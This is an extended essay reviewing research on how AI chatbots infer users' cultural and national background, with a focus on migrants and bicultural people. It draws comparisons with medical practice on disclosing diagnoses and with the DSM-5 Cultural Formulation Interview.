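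Weighting the two cultures more accurately would not solve this. According to *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons*, some people keep their two cultures separate. They need one culture's answer at a time, while people who blend the two may have habits that are typical of neither country.

One repair is to let *B* stand for combinations, such as "grew up in Iran, lives in Canada". The mathematics still works, but ten countries give 90 such pairs, and a model's training data will contain much less about most of them than about either country alone. People who share a combination will also disagree with each other. I think it is better to let *B* stand for the question's reference point rather than the user's identity. The model then has to work out which country's norms the user needs, which can be Canada's for the price of a chair in Toronto and Iran's for a present to an aunt in Tehran.

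### Users whose cues disagree

CAPRI can't show how models handle such a user, because the two cues in a conversation always point to the same country. In the conversations about buying a chair, Emily Johnson wants it delivered to the American postcode 90210 and Wang Wei to a Chinese one. A migrant might have a Chinese name and an American postcode, but the models' almost perfect guesses apply only to people whose name, address and phone number all point to the same country.

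The researchers also left the UK out of the questions on distance and room size because British usage is mixed. Road signs use miles, for example, while people prefer metres for shorter lengths. Leaving the UK out was reasonable, since there was no single correct answer to score against. People with two backgrounds present the same difficulty, but there are too many of them to leave out.

Miao and colleagues paid people to check the dataset, and many of these checkers lived between cultures themselves. They had to have lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past 15 years, but most now lived in the US or the UK. The researchers first asked them where various celebrities came from, to bring the culture to mind, much as the pictures were meant to do in the frame-switching experiments. The checkers then chose the expected unit 91 per cent of the time. The researchers discarded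 the work of people who had not engaged with the task, some of whom had used only the units of the country where they now lived. Discarding that work makes sense when checking a dataset, but some migrants may want the units of their current country for themselves.

Papers in this field often treat a country as a culture. The survey *CultureMINE* (2026) reports that 72.8 per cent of the papers it covers use language as the main stand-in for culture, 22.2 per cent use a country or region, and 5 per cent use something else.

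Some communities fit no single country even if none of their members has moved. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studied nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border. GPT-5.1 reduced such a people to one nation in 10.1 per cent of its English answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 62.6 per cent of its Chinese ones. One model answered yes when asked whether the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, then denied any such connection when it described that culture at length. Across the whole study, models that got the yes-or-no question right did not write noticeably better descriptions, so having the fact was not enough, as in CAPRI.

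For units, a model can avoid guessing by giving both. "40 °C (104 °F)" suits Antoine, James and anyone who grew up with one scale and now lives with the other. This is a short form of conditional answer. CAPRI's instructions didn't allow it because they required one value and one unit.

### Guesses that affect only some advice

In August 2026 a contributor to the forum LessWrong posted informal tests of three much stronger models, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The tests concerned class, gender and race more than nationality. When the models invented characters, José earned about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed that both earned $4,000 a month.

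In another test, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and a flat that was hard to heat. Both then asked the same salary question. Gemini suggested about $147,500 for the first and $145,000 for the second. When asked afterwards what each user already earned, it guessed $800,000 to $1 million for the first and about $85,000 for the second. Claude showed the same pattern, and GPT-5.6 declined to name a figure but listed the cues.

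Book and holiday recommendations, however, did vary with how the user came across. A cheerful message with an emoji tended to get romantic novels, and a blunt one got science fiction and thrillers. Users who seemed female got travel advice that stressed safety and wellness, while those who seemed male got more suggestions for surfing and nightlife. The contributor guesses that training has taught models to keep such inferences out of advice where they would look like discrimination, but to allow them where they look like personalisation.

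This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The tests were small, and an emoji may indicate a reader's taste regardless of their gender. Gemini may also have worked out the incomes only when asked, in which case it was not withholding a guess when it gave the salary advice.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, address that last doubt for open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. After a model had seen only a user's name, they could read the user's likely gender and race from its internal activity. When they altered the signal for race, the model's guess about where the user's parents came from shifted between Nigeria and France. So models can form such a guess without being asked.

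Their results are also evidence against a clear boundary between serious advice and matters of taste. When users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98 per cent of the requests and asked for more context. But when its stored notes included the user's liking for a sport associated with men, it chose the more stereotypically male of two jobs in 82.7 per cent of cases, compared with 62.5 per cent for sports associated with women. GPT-5 is older than the models in the LessWrong tests, and a forced choice between two jobs exaggerates small leanings. Still, a model may act on a trait it has guessed even if it refuses to use that trait when the user states it.

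### Is a guess harmless if it changes nothing?

Miao and colleagues and the LessWrong contributor saw similar behaviour but judged it in opposite ways. The difference is whether the model's guess about the user bears on what the user needs. A model that recognises that a user is French serves him badly by answering in Fahrenheit, but one that recognises that a user is wealthy probably treats her fairly by giving her the same salary advice as everyone else.

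There is a good case that a guess about where a user is from does no harm if the model never acts on it. It is hard to understand a message without forming some idea of who wrote it, and a shopkeeper who notices an accent but charges the usual price wrongs nobody. Many users also seem comfortable with models making inferences about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a research tool had drawn from their chats. The average comfort rating was about 4 out of 5, and participants were more curious than upset.

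But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and some of those inferences were correct. One participant felt that an accurate inference touching on gender identity was "a little bit of a violation". Participants were also much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot company using them. Their comfort therefore depended partly on what would happen to a guess afterwards, and a guess that changes nothing today may still be used later.

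It is also hard to establish that a guess has changed nothing. A model that gives the same salary advice wherever it thinks users are from may still give them different holiday recommendations. A model can also serve migrants worse without guessing their origin. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open models requests for help with writing, in versions that differed in fluency. The least fluent English got substantially worse replies than the most fluent. Users would see an ordinary answer and nothing to suggest that someone else had received a better one.

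Sometimes a guess about where a user is from should change the answer. If the woman in Oslo mentions Lahore, a model may correctly infer that her relatives expect her to support her brother, yet still tell her that adults are responsible for themselves. That answer doesn't stereotype her, but it takes her friends' norms as the standard and leaves out the expectation that made her ask.

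## Family advice that shifts with language and stated origin

Advice about family duty is harder to test than thermometer readings because there is no correct answer to check it against. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten dilemmas about family, work and health to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of imaginary users from ten countries. The audit then compared the 840 answers with World Values Survey responses from those countries.

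Many migrants will recognise one of the dilemmas from the months before they left. The user has a career opportunity abroad that would transform their future. They are the eldest child, their parents are ageing and need regular support, and the younger siblings can't manage alone. The extended family and the community think the eldest has a duty to stay. The parents say they will be fine, but the user can see they are struggling and asks what to do.

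Each dilemma had up to four versions:

- English, with no country mentioned
- the main language of the user's country, with no country mentioned
- that language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
- English, with the same sentence

Jeripity Venkata used the plain English version only for the United States, producing 30 answers, and the other three versions for the other nine countries, producing 810. Two more AI models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, then rated every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit used the average of their ratings.

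To get a benchmark, Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to a survey question and converted each country's average response to the same five-point scale. The result for an answer is then a subtraction:

*gap = score of the answer − benchmark for the user's country*

For the eldest child, the benchmark was 2.56 for India, 4.65 for the United States and 5.00 for Germany. An answer that scored 4 would count as 1.44 points too individualist for an Indian user, 0.65 points too collectivist for an American and 1 point too collectivist for a German.

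The average gap was +0.76, so the advice was more individualist than the benchmark. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85, and India's was +0.82. Japan was the only country with a negative gap, −0.43, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as hierarchical and group-minded. The eldest child's dilemma was one of eight on which the advice leaned individualist. It leaned furthest when a husband and both families wanted a newly married woman to give up her career.

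### A benchmark built on the wrong questions

These gaps mean much less than they seem to, because most of the survey questions have little to do with the dilemmas. The benchmark for the eldest child comes from question 31, which the audit describes as a question about obedience. In the World Values Survey questionnaire, that question is about whether men make better business executives than women. Question 38 is about whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which is almost exactly the eldest child's problem, but the audit did not use it.

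The audit also used the wrong survey question for most of the other dilemmas. For the two about marriage, it measured attitudes to divorce with question 45, which is about greater respect for authority. Divorce is question 185, as the German data file from the World Values Survey (2023) shows. The questions it used for deference and for women's careers are about confidence in the government and in universities. Only question 6, on the importance of religion, matches its description.

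The benchmark values suggest that the question numbers are not misprints. On "deference", Mexico and Brazil come out as far less deferential than Germany or the United States, and China as the most deferential. That ranking would be odd for deference, but it makes sense for confidence in the government, which surveys usually find to be high in China and low in Mexico and Brazil.

The scale is also a problem. A country's average can be 5.00 only if every respondent gave the most extreme answer, so the audit probably stretched the scale to run from the lowest-scoring country to the highest. As a result, advice cannot score as more individualist than Japan's benchmark on the four of ten dilemmas where it is 5.00, or as less individualist than Nigeria's on the two where it is 1.00.

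The contrast between Nigeria and Japan therefore comes mostly from the benchmarks. The published scores average about 3.9 for answers to Nigerian users and 3.7 for answers to Japanese users, while the survey values used as benchmarks average about 2.1 and 4.1. The survey values account for roughly nine-tenths of the gap between +1.85 and −0.43, and the advice accounts for the rest.

The audit also had one author and no human raters. Its two AI judges agreed only moderately, with scores that correlated at 0.575, so one judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. The judges received the user's country but not the dilemma, so their ratings may partly reflect assumptions about that country. None of the imaginary users was a migrant. Each had one country and wrote in its language or in English.

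Comparisons between answers don't depend on the survey, so they remain valid even though the benchmark is faulty. They are also the more useful part of the audit for people who live between cultures.

### The same question, typed in Toronto

Suppose an eldest daughter took the job abroad, now lives in Toronto, and wonders whether to return to India to look after her parents. She can ask an AI in Hindi or English, with or without mentioning where she is from. The audit did not include her question, but its Indian results suggest how much these choices could affect the advice she gets.

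| What the user types | Average score (1 = collectivist, 5 = individualist) |
|---|---|
| English, no country | 4.23 |
| Hindi, no country | 3.15 |
| Hindi, with "I am from India" | 2.93 |
| English, with "I am from India" | 3.05 |

These are averages over all ten dilemmas and all three models. The score for plain English comes from the American baseline, but a woman in Toronto who gave no hint of her origin would send the same kind of message. Adding one sentence moved the advice by more than a point, from clearly individualist to roughly balanced. Writing in Hindi moved it almost as far, even when the user did not mention India.

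Some of the drop could come from the judges, who knew that these users were Indian. The Nigerian results provide a rough check. Jeripity Venkata used English as Nigeria's language, so a Nigerian user who mentioned no country sent the same text as the American one. The averages were 4.17 and 4.23, so knowing the country seems to have made little difference to the judges here. It also means that a third of the "Nigerian" answers went to users who had given no sign of being Nigerian, so those answers can hardly count as failures to adapt to the user's background.

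Hindi was unusual, since answers in the seven other languages averaged between 3.90 and 4.10 when users mentioned no country, near the American baseline. For Mexican users, the stated country mattered more than the language. Answers averaged 4.05 when they only wrote in Spanish and 3.52 when they added that they were from Mexico.

To isolate the effect of language, Jeripity Venkata compared users who stated their country in their own language with users who stated it in English. The native language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. Both effects are tiny, and neither clearly passes the stricter statistical threshold that Jeripity Venkata applied to the main result to allow for testing three models. If they are real, they are hard to reconcile with the view that a user's language is a definite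 sign of their values, because it shifted two models' advice in opposite directions.

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026), a larger study, also found that language and identity are not interchangeable. Won and Hu gave eight models 600 questions about interpersonal problems from an internet forum, 150 of them about family. In one version, the model read and answered each question in another language, and the researchers translated its answer into English. In the other, it answered in English "as a native speaker" of that language.

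The two versions gave different advice. Asked about a boyfriend who always responds to criticism by saying he didn't mean to, GPT-5.5 suggested in Korean telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When it answered in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility. When the models had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing and taking a less direct approach, the version imitating a native speaker chose confrontation more often. Won and Hu warn that their results describe models and are not evidence about real communities. Their instruction also told the model whom to imitate, which is different from a user saying where she is from. Still, the results are a reason not to treat an imitation of a Korean speaker as a substitute for an answer in Korean.

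Language can also affect advice on subjects unrelated to family. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, put 20 everyday questions, such as how to sleep better or invest retirement savings, to five small and mid-sized open models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. They translated the answers into English and asked another model which of six cultures each one reflected. In most cases it picked the culture associated with the original language. The questions were meant to be culturally neutral, though one gives a house price in lakhs, an Indian unit of 100,000.

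The answers were also worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher. With models like these, the daughter in Toronto who writes in Hindi might get advice that is both more Indian and lower in quality.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed more than 300,000 real conversations from two weeks in May 2026 and found differences between languages, according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic. The Decoder reports that it was more inclined to question assumptions and ask for evidence in English and Russian. For someone deciding whether to leave her job and move back to India, this could matter as much as any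 tendency to favour family. Claude might encourage whatever plan she arrives with if she writes in Hindi, but look for flaws in it if she writes in English. The researchers "aren't yet sure how much of this variation is desirable", as quoted by hilaryan in *One Model, Many Personalities*.

None of these cues establishes which norms the daughter wants the answer to use. Like the woman in Oslo who types in Urdu, she may have chosen her language only for convenience. "I am from India" is also ambiguous. People in Delhi have little reason to tell a chatbot this, but someone in Toronto might well mention it. She could mean that she shares her family's view of an eldest child's duty, or that she needs help explaining to them why she doesn't.

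### Western bias, or taking the user's side?

The advice leaned towards the individual even when it was not compared with the survey benchmark. Answers to the plain English version averaged 4.23 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. DeepSeek-V3 also rated how far the answers promoted personal autonomy, and the average over the whole audit was about 4.6 out of 5.

Jeripity Venkata attributes this to Western bias. Much of the advice in the models' training data comes from English self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, and many of the people who rate answers during training live in individualist societies. Other findings fit this explanation. *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports on a Harvard study in which models' answers to the World Values Survey were closest to those of Western societies. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment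 Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models put values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured values such as harmony. If good advice simply meant putting autonomy first, developers in both places would probably have arrived at it.

But the models' advice may just support what the user wants, which most of the dilemmas make plain. The newly married woman says she does not want to give up her career, the student hates the degree their parents chose, and the person with severe anxiety feels they need help. Encouraging the woman to keep her job supports her stated wish, wherever she lives.

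Her case also shows how treating a national average as the right answer can go wrong. India's benchmark for this dilemma is 1.00, so only an answer that strongly favoured her husband and the two families over her would match it. Correcting the faulty survey question might raise that number, but the problem would remain, because she is Indian too and has just said she disagrees, however many Indians think a wife should stay at home.

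The eldest child's dilemma is a fairer test, because the user is torn. They call the opportunity life-changing but have also noticed that their parents are struggling. A model can leave the decision to the user and still take the family seriously, for instance by explaining how to arrange care from abroad and what the user might give up by staying. It can also assume that a sensible adult takes the job, and treat the parents as an obstacle. Both answers could score high for supporting autonomy, but only the second pushes the user to leave.

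Reversing the user's wish would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose an eldest son wants to stay with his parents, and his friends keep telling him to take the job. A model that supports users in what they want should help him stay as readily as it helps someone else leave. If it keeps bringing up the job he is giving up, it is favouring a particular way of life. The audit contains no reversed dilemmas, so it can't show which explanation is right.

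Neither explanation alone easily accounts for the effect of "I am from India." The sentence does not change what the user wants, so a model that only took her side would have little reason to change its advice, and a model that applied Western norms to everyone would have none. Yet the average score fell by more than a point. Part of the change may be useful, such as more help with talking to relatives. But the newly married woman may also have received less support for keeping her job because she mentioned where she was from. For a migrant who left partly to escape family expectations, that would be worse than the Western default.

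National averages still have some use because a chatbot's defaults are hard to notice. If it gave a million people in Lagos advice that hardly anyone there would give, a survey might be the only way to find out. With well-matched questions, an average can reveal a lean in the chatbot's advice across many conversations, but it can't establish what one person should hear.

It is even less suitable for migrants, because the World Values Survey interviews people in the country where they live. If the survey reached the woman in Toronto, it would count her answers as Canadian. India's average comes from people who live in India, and according to the evidence in the opening section, migrants' values tend to differ from those of both countries.

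### Would a smaller group do better?

One might replace the national average with the average for a smaller group, such as Hindu women in their thirties. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models emulate the values of such groups in Singapore, which has large Chinese, Malay and Indian communities and several religions. It divides 2,012 World Values Survey respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and by pairs of these traits, to form 98 groups of at least 30 people.

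The team took each group's most common answer to a question as its view, and measured how much the groups disagreed with this formula:

*diversity = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m) ÷ log₂(min(S, C))*

Here *p(m)* is the share of groups whose most common answer is *m*, *S* is the number of groups and *C* is the number of possible answers. The score is 0 if every group has the same most common answer and approaches 1 as the groups spread out over the options.

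One question was how worried people were about a war involving their country. Of the 12 groups defined by sex and age, the four groups of women aged 35 and over most often answered "very much". The other eight, younger women and men of every age, most often answered "not much". With shares of one-third and two-thirds, the formula's numerator is 0.92. There were four possible answers, so the denominator is log₂ 4, or 2, and the score for this division is 0.46. A national average would hide this difference between the groups.

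The groups differed most on religious questions and least on questions about trust and social ties. All the groups had the same most common answer on only 49 of the 214 questions.

GPT-4.1, now an older model, correctly predicted a group's most common answer 57.4 per cent of the time. Extra training on the survey data raised the accuracy of seven small open models by an average of 17.4 percentage points, even on combinations of traits left out of the training. The training improved their conversational answers, which are closer to what a user would see, much less.

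The models were better at predicting the views of young, male, Chinese and Christian groups. The extra training narrowed the gaps between groups in how often the models were right, but widened the gaps in how far off their wrong answers were. A system that adapted to smaller groups might work best for those it already predicted well, and give a less accurate prediction for a Malay woman in her sixties than for a young Chinese man.

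Even a perfect prediction of a group's most common answer could be wrong for most of its members, because their answers may be split among several others. Tan and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that group membership determines a person's preferences. Sorensen (2025) adds in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that values can vary within one individual, which no division into smaller groups can capture.

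### How much migrants rely on what a chatbot tells them

Shifts in advice matter more if people act on it. Zhang, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *The News Says, the Bot Says*, studied 144 people in Virginia: 48 immigrants from China, 48 immigrants from Vietnam and 48 people who had grown up in the state. Everyone read the same four news articles about housing and could ask Microsoft's Copilot chatbot questions. Then, without access to the articles or the chatbot, they retold each story for someone with a background like their own.

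Both immigrant groups asked for practical guidance, such as what to do about the rent, more often than the locals did. The expected number of such questions was 93 per cent higher for the Chinese group and 145 per cent higher for the Vietnamese group, after adjusting for age, gender, experience with chatbots and a few other differences. Both groups asked much less than the locals about the wider effects of the news or for facts that the articles had left out, so they were less likely to ask the kind of question that might expose a weak answer.

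Their retellings showed a similar pattern. When participants gave the listener a suggestion, the odds that it drew on the chatbot's replies were about nine times as high for Chinese immigrants as for locals, and about fifty times as high for Vietnamese immigrants. The second figure is almost useless as an estimate of the effect's size, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 597. The direction is more believable because it was the same in both immigrant groups.

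All the immigrants had limited English, which may explain much of this. A person who struggles to read an article has good reason to rely on a tool that can explain it in Vietnamese. Housing news is also very different from family duty, and people who follow a chatbot's advice on rent may ignore its views on their parents. The international students in the opening section preferred to discuss delicate matters with other people.

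Participants could choose a language for each question. The Chinese group asked 316 of its 699 questions in Mandarin, and the Vietnamese group asked 316 of its 557 in Vietnamese. Both groups used two languages for the same task, on the same articles, within an hour. The daughter in Toronto might likewise ask about her parents in Hindi one evening and in English the next, and mistake the difference between the two answers for a change in the case for going home.

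## Asking the user: a design workshop and the practice of medicine

If a chatbot can't tell whose norms the daughter in Toronto wants it to use, it could ask her. A small workshop gives some idea of whether people would welcome such questions. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshop, held over two days in summer 2026 with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic people aged 18 to 24 in a large city on the American West Coast.

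On the first day, participants had two 15-minute conversations with ChatGPT about subjects such as social anxiety, parental pressure and immigration, and then wrote reviews of its replies. The researchers had asked them to draw on their own lives and to imagine what another young person of colour might want to know, so some of their messages were partly invented. On the second day, four teams sketched the chatbot they would rather have.

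One woman wrote to ChatGPT as an Asian international student who was burnt out and felt she had to succeed because of her parents' sacrifices. She began by giving her age, gender and country of origin. ChatGPT described her as "an immigrant building a life in a new country" and added that many adult children of immigrants struggled with the same question. She said this mistake made the rest of the advice less relevant. The mistake matters because an international student may be going home in two years, and her parents are probably still there, so she may soon be back among the customs she grew up with.

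Other participants complained that ChatGPT had not adapted at all. A woman with several Asian backgrounds found that on cultural subjects it "remained too neutral, which read as unhelpful and uninformed". An international student asked about academic stress and got general tips that would suit any student. ChatGPT also suggested that she open up to a friend, which she thought assumed a culture where people talk easily about mental health.

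Participants wanted the chatbot to ask about them. One was tired of having to keep explaining herself and suggested a page for background information, like the form new patients fill in at a clinic. Her idea became a pop-up questionnaire in one team's design. It covers ethnicity, immigration history, place of residence, household dynamics and formative experiences. Users answer with buttons and can opt out. The chatbot saves the answers, uses them in every later conversation and repeats the questions from time to time. It also asks an open-ended question about whether there is anything it needs to know about the user that would affect their situation.

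The open question seems better than the form. The student had already told ChatGPT her country of origin, and it still treated her as an immigrant. It lacked the fact that she was there to study, or perhaps the ability to use that fact, and a box for ethnicity would have supplied neither. A saved form also has the drawbacks of any fixed profile. Nor does telling a chatbot more guarantee better advice. Several participants were surprised that ChatGPT's temporary mode, which had no access to their past chats, gave them much the same answers as their own accounts.

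Thirteen people can't represent young adults of colour in one city, let alone migrants in general. The researchers recruited them partly through earlier youth programmes and community groups, whose members may be unusually willing to talk about identity. People also expect to talk about themselves when they want help with their mental health, so the findings may not apply to requests such as converting an oven temperature. The participants sketched the questionnaire but didn't use it, so the workshop is evidence that they liked the idea, not that it improves advice.

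Research with migrants in Finland suggests something similar. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) held individual workshops with young migrants and interviewed AI practitioners, public-sector workers, policy experts and social scientists. Both groups hoped that conversational AI could help young migrants get to know the host culture before they moved, explore their home culture and reconcile the two identities, but they also worried about cultural bias. A chatbot that makes users pick one culture at the start poorly serves those who want help combining two.

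The international students Nourian and colleagues interviewed wanted shorter, step-by-step replies, with follow-up questions so that the AI could learn more about their circumstances. They feared stereotyped answers, so they also wanted it to make fewer assumptions about them. One student wanted the app to begin by asking "which domain I want to focus on", a question about the task that doesn't require labelling the person.

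### Whether to tell a patient that she has cancer

Medicine faced the same choice decades earlier. In 1961, 90 per cent of American doctors in one survey did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97 per cent had a policy of telling them. Doctors who now saw openness as a duty began to meet families who wanted them to keep quiet.

*Cultural Differences in Patients’ Preferences for Paternalism* describes the case of Mrs Y, a sixty-year-old Japanese American woman who went to an American emergency room with a fever and bruises. Her family learned that she had leukaemia and insisted on their right to keep it from her. The doctors told her anyway because they thought it essential that she make her own decisions. The family and the doctors followed the norms of different communities, and neither could tell from those norms how much Mrs Y herself wanted to know.

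In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) examined how far such preferences follow ethnicity. They interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers described a patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should say that the patient would probably die, and whether the doctor, the family or the patient should mainly decide about life support.

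| Group | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |

In all four groups, at least 90 per cent thought the doctor should tell the family. They disagreed about whether the doctor should also tell the patient, and ethnicity predicted people's views better than age, income, education or religion.

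The differences in the table are large, but knowing a patient's ethnic group would help a doctor only a little in deciding whether to disclose the diagnosis. If she followed the majority in each group, she would withhold the diagnosis from Korean Americans and tell everyone else, which would match the views of about 586 of the 800 people. If she ignored ethnicity and told everybody, her choice would match about 574. The difference is only about 12 people because Korean Americans were almost evenly divided and most people in the other three groups favoured telling.

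Adapting to each group's majority would help more with the prognosis, matching about 498 people's views compared with 430 for telling everyone. It would still be wrong for more than a third of the people asked. A doctor who wrongly withholds a prognosis can share it later, though the patient may have lost time that mattered, but she can't take back news that a patient didn't want.

Even these figures probably make the group rule look more accurate than it is, because the interviewers asked about "a patient", not the person answering. A man may think that doctors should generally spare patients such news and still want to hear his own. The Los Angeles Times (1995) confused the two questions and also reversed the result. It reported that 65 per cent of Mexican Americans would not want to know if they had a fatal illness, when 65 per cent had said that the doctor should tell a patient about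 the cancer.

### Adapting in one respect and not in another

Blackhall and colleagues also measured acculturation with a scale based on the language people used, the media they followed and the people they spent time with. About a fifth of the Mexican Americans scored high. Of these, 83 per cent thought the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, compared with 60 per cent of those who scored low. For the prognosis, the figures were 62 and 44 per cent.

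Acculturation made no clear difference, however, to views on who should decide about life support. Thirty-six per cent of the high scorers and 42 per cent of the low scorers said the patient should decide. The high-scoring group had only about 40 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the pattern fits Berry's observation that people adapt more in some parts of life than in others. Someone may come to share the host country's view that patients should know the truth and still think that the family should make the decision, so asking "How American do you feel?" would not settle both questions. Searight and Gafford (2005), in *Cultural Diversity at the End of Life*, also treat breaking bad news and deciding on treatment as separate dimensions.

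Years spent in the United States did not reliably predict acculturation. More than 90 per cent of the Mexican Americans had lived there for at least ten years, and most of those still scored low. None of the Korean Americans scored high, so the study can't show how acculturation affected them. But their views differed by age. Only 25 per cent of those aged 81 or older thought the doctor should disclose the cancer, compared with 52 per cent of the younger ones.

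Relatives' accounts of the custom can also mislead. *Breaking bad news* (Tse, Chong and Fok, 2004) reports that many families in Hong Kong object to telling the patient, and that doctors often comply. Yet most people surveyed there said they would want to be told. A doctor who asks a son about "our culture" may therefore get an honest answer that most patients would reject. A chatbot has the same problem if it learns a community's norms mainly from people who speak for the community.

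### Offering the truth

Blackhall and colleagues warned that their results could not predict any one patient's attitude with certainty, and they did not propose separate rules for Korean and European Americans. They recommended asking patients whether they want to know about their illness and take part in decisions, or would prefer their family to handle both. In a 1993 article, the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman had described a similar approach, which he called "offering truth," in which the doctor offers the information and the patient decides how much of it to hear.

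The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Negotiating a Request for Nondisclosure* shows how this can work when a son asks the doctor not to tell his mother the truth. The doctor explains that she will ask his mother how she wants to handle the matter. If his mother prefers to leave things to her relatives, the doctor will work through him. If she wants to be involved, the doctor must tell her the truth. The doctor then tells the mother what her son has said about the family's usual practice and asks, "Is this how you want me to proceed in your case?" Depending on the answer, the doctor may also ask who should make the decisions.

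The wording mentions the custom but doesn't assume that the patient follows it. She can accept it for this illness without having to declare herself Korean or American, traditional or modern.

Timing matters too. I.M. Matters (2008), a newsletter for American specialists in internal medicine, discusses a patient whose sons don't want her to know that she has terminal cancer. It recommends asking such a patient about her wishes at the very beginning. If the doctor waits until the results are in to ask how much she wants to know, she may guess that the news is bad. The Catholic Health Association's *Care Across Cultures* trains doctors to find out each patient's preferences "regardless of culture". Asking every patient also avoids suggesting that the doctor has noticed an accent.

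But asking a patient who should make the decisions also takes a position on autonomy, because it gives that choice to her. A family that wants to shield a mother from the whole subject may feel that the doctor has broken the custom just by raising it. This may be unavoidable, since staying silent would put the family's norm ahead of any wish she has to know. The case for asking is that it leaves her the most choice. She can easily hand every decision to her sons, but she can't ask to take part if she knows nothing of her illness. Blackhall and colleagues warn of a related risk, that forcing autonomy on a patient who doesn't want it may be another version of "doctor knows best".

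### An interview that asks what matters

Psychiatrists have gone further and written out the questions in the Cultural Formulation Interview, which appeared in 2013 in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. According to *Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview*, it has 16 core questions, a separate version for relatives, and 12 extra modules for particular groups or situations.

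The clinician begins the interview by asking what problem has brought the patient in, how she would describe it to her family or community, and what she thinks is causing it. The clinician asks about background and identity only later, giving examples such as language, family origin and faith. The patient says which aspects matter most to her, and then whether any of them make a difference to the problem. The remaining questions cover how she has coped, what help she has sought and what she wants now. The last one is about misunderstandings that can arise when a doctor and patient have different backgrounds or expectations.

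When asked about her culture, a patient can name two cultures or none, and she can say that her background is important to her but has nothing to do with her insomnia. If a form just records her ethnicity, someone else has to decide whether it is relevant.

Roberto Lewis-Fernández and colleagues tested the interview in six countries with 318 patients and 75 clinicians. *Culture hidden in plain sight* explains that they wanted to know whether it was workable in routine care, acceptable to patients and clinicians, and useful for gathering information. Both groups rated it positively on all three. Clinicians were least enthusiastic about fitting it into their work, but their ratings improved after the first interview, and later interviews took less time. The trial had no comparison group, so it could not establish whether the questions led to better diagnoses or treatment.

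Some later studies have been less encouraging. When Shariati, Keshavarz-Akhlaghi and colleagues (2018), in *The Content Validity of the Cultural Formulation Interview (CFI)*, had a panel assess a Persian translation, the questions scored 0.51 on an index of how well they suited their purpose, where researchers usually look for about 0.8. Questions about culture evidently carry assumptions of their own and may need more than a good translation. In Sweden, Viksten Assel, Åhlén and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview in the child mental health assessment*, stopped a trial with parents early because they had recruited only 57 of the 248 participants they needed after 18 months. The shortfall may reflect busy clinics more than the interview itself, but an interview that clinics struggle to fit in will not reach many patients.

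A chatbot user would not answer 16 questions to find out what to wear to a wedding. A chatbot could more easily adopt the interview's order, asking first about the problem and then whether the user's background affects it.

### When a question is worth its cost

Whether a chatbot should ask depends on how much trouble the question causes and how much harm it prevents. One can compare the responses by calculating an expected cost for each:

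*expected cost = cost of the response itself + (chance of a wrong answer × harm of a wrong answer)*

One user might ask how hot it is outside when the chatbot doesn't know whether she uses Celsius or Fahrenheit. Another might write that her parents have found a man they want her to marry, and ask what to tell them. All the numbers below are invented and are measured in points, where one point is the bother of answering one simple question.

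| Matter and response | Cost of the response itself | Chance of a wrong answer | Harm if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units: guess | 0 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Units: ask | 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 1.04 |
| Units: give both | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Marriage: guess | 0 | 0.40 | 200 | 80 |
| Marriage: ask | 5 | 0.05 | 200 | 15 |
| Marriage: conditional answer | 3 | 0.10 | 200 | 23 |

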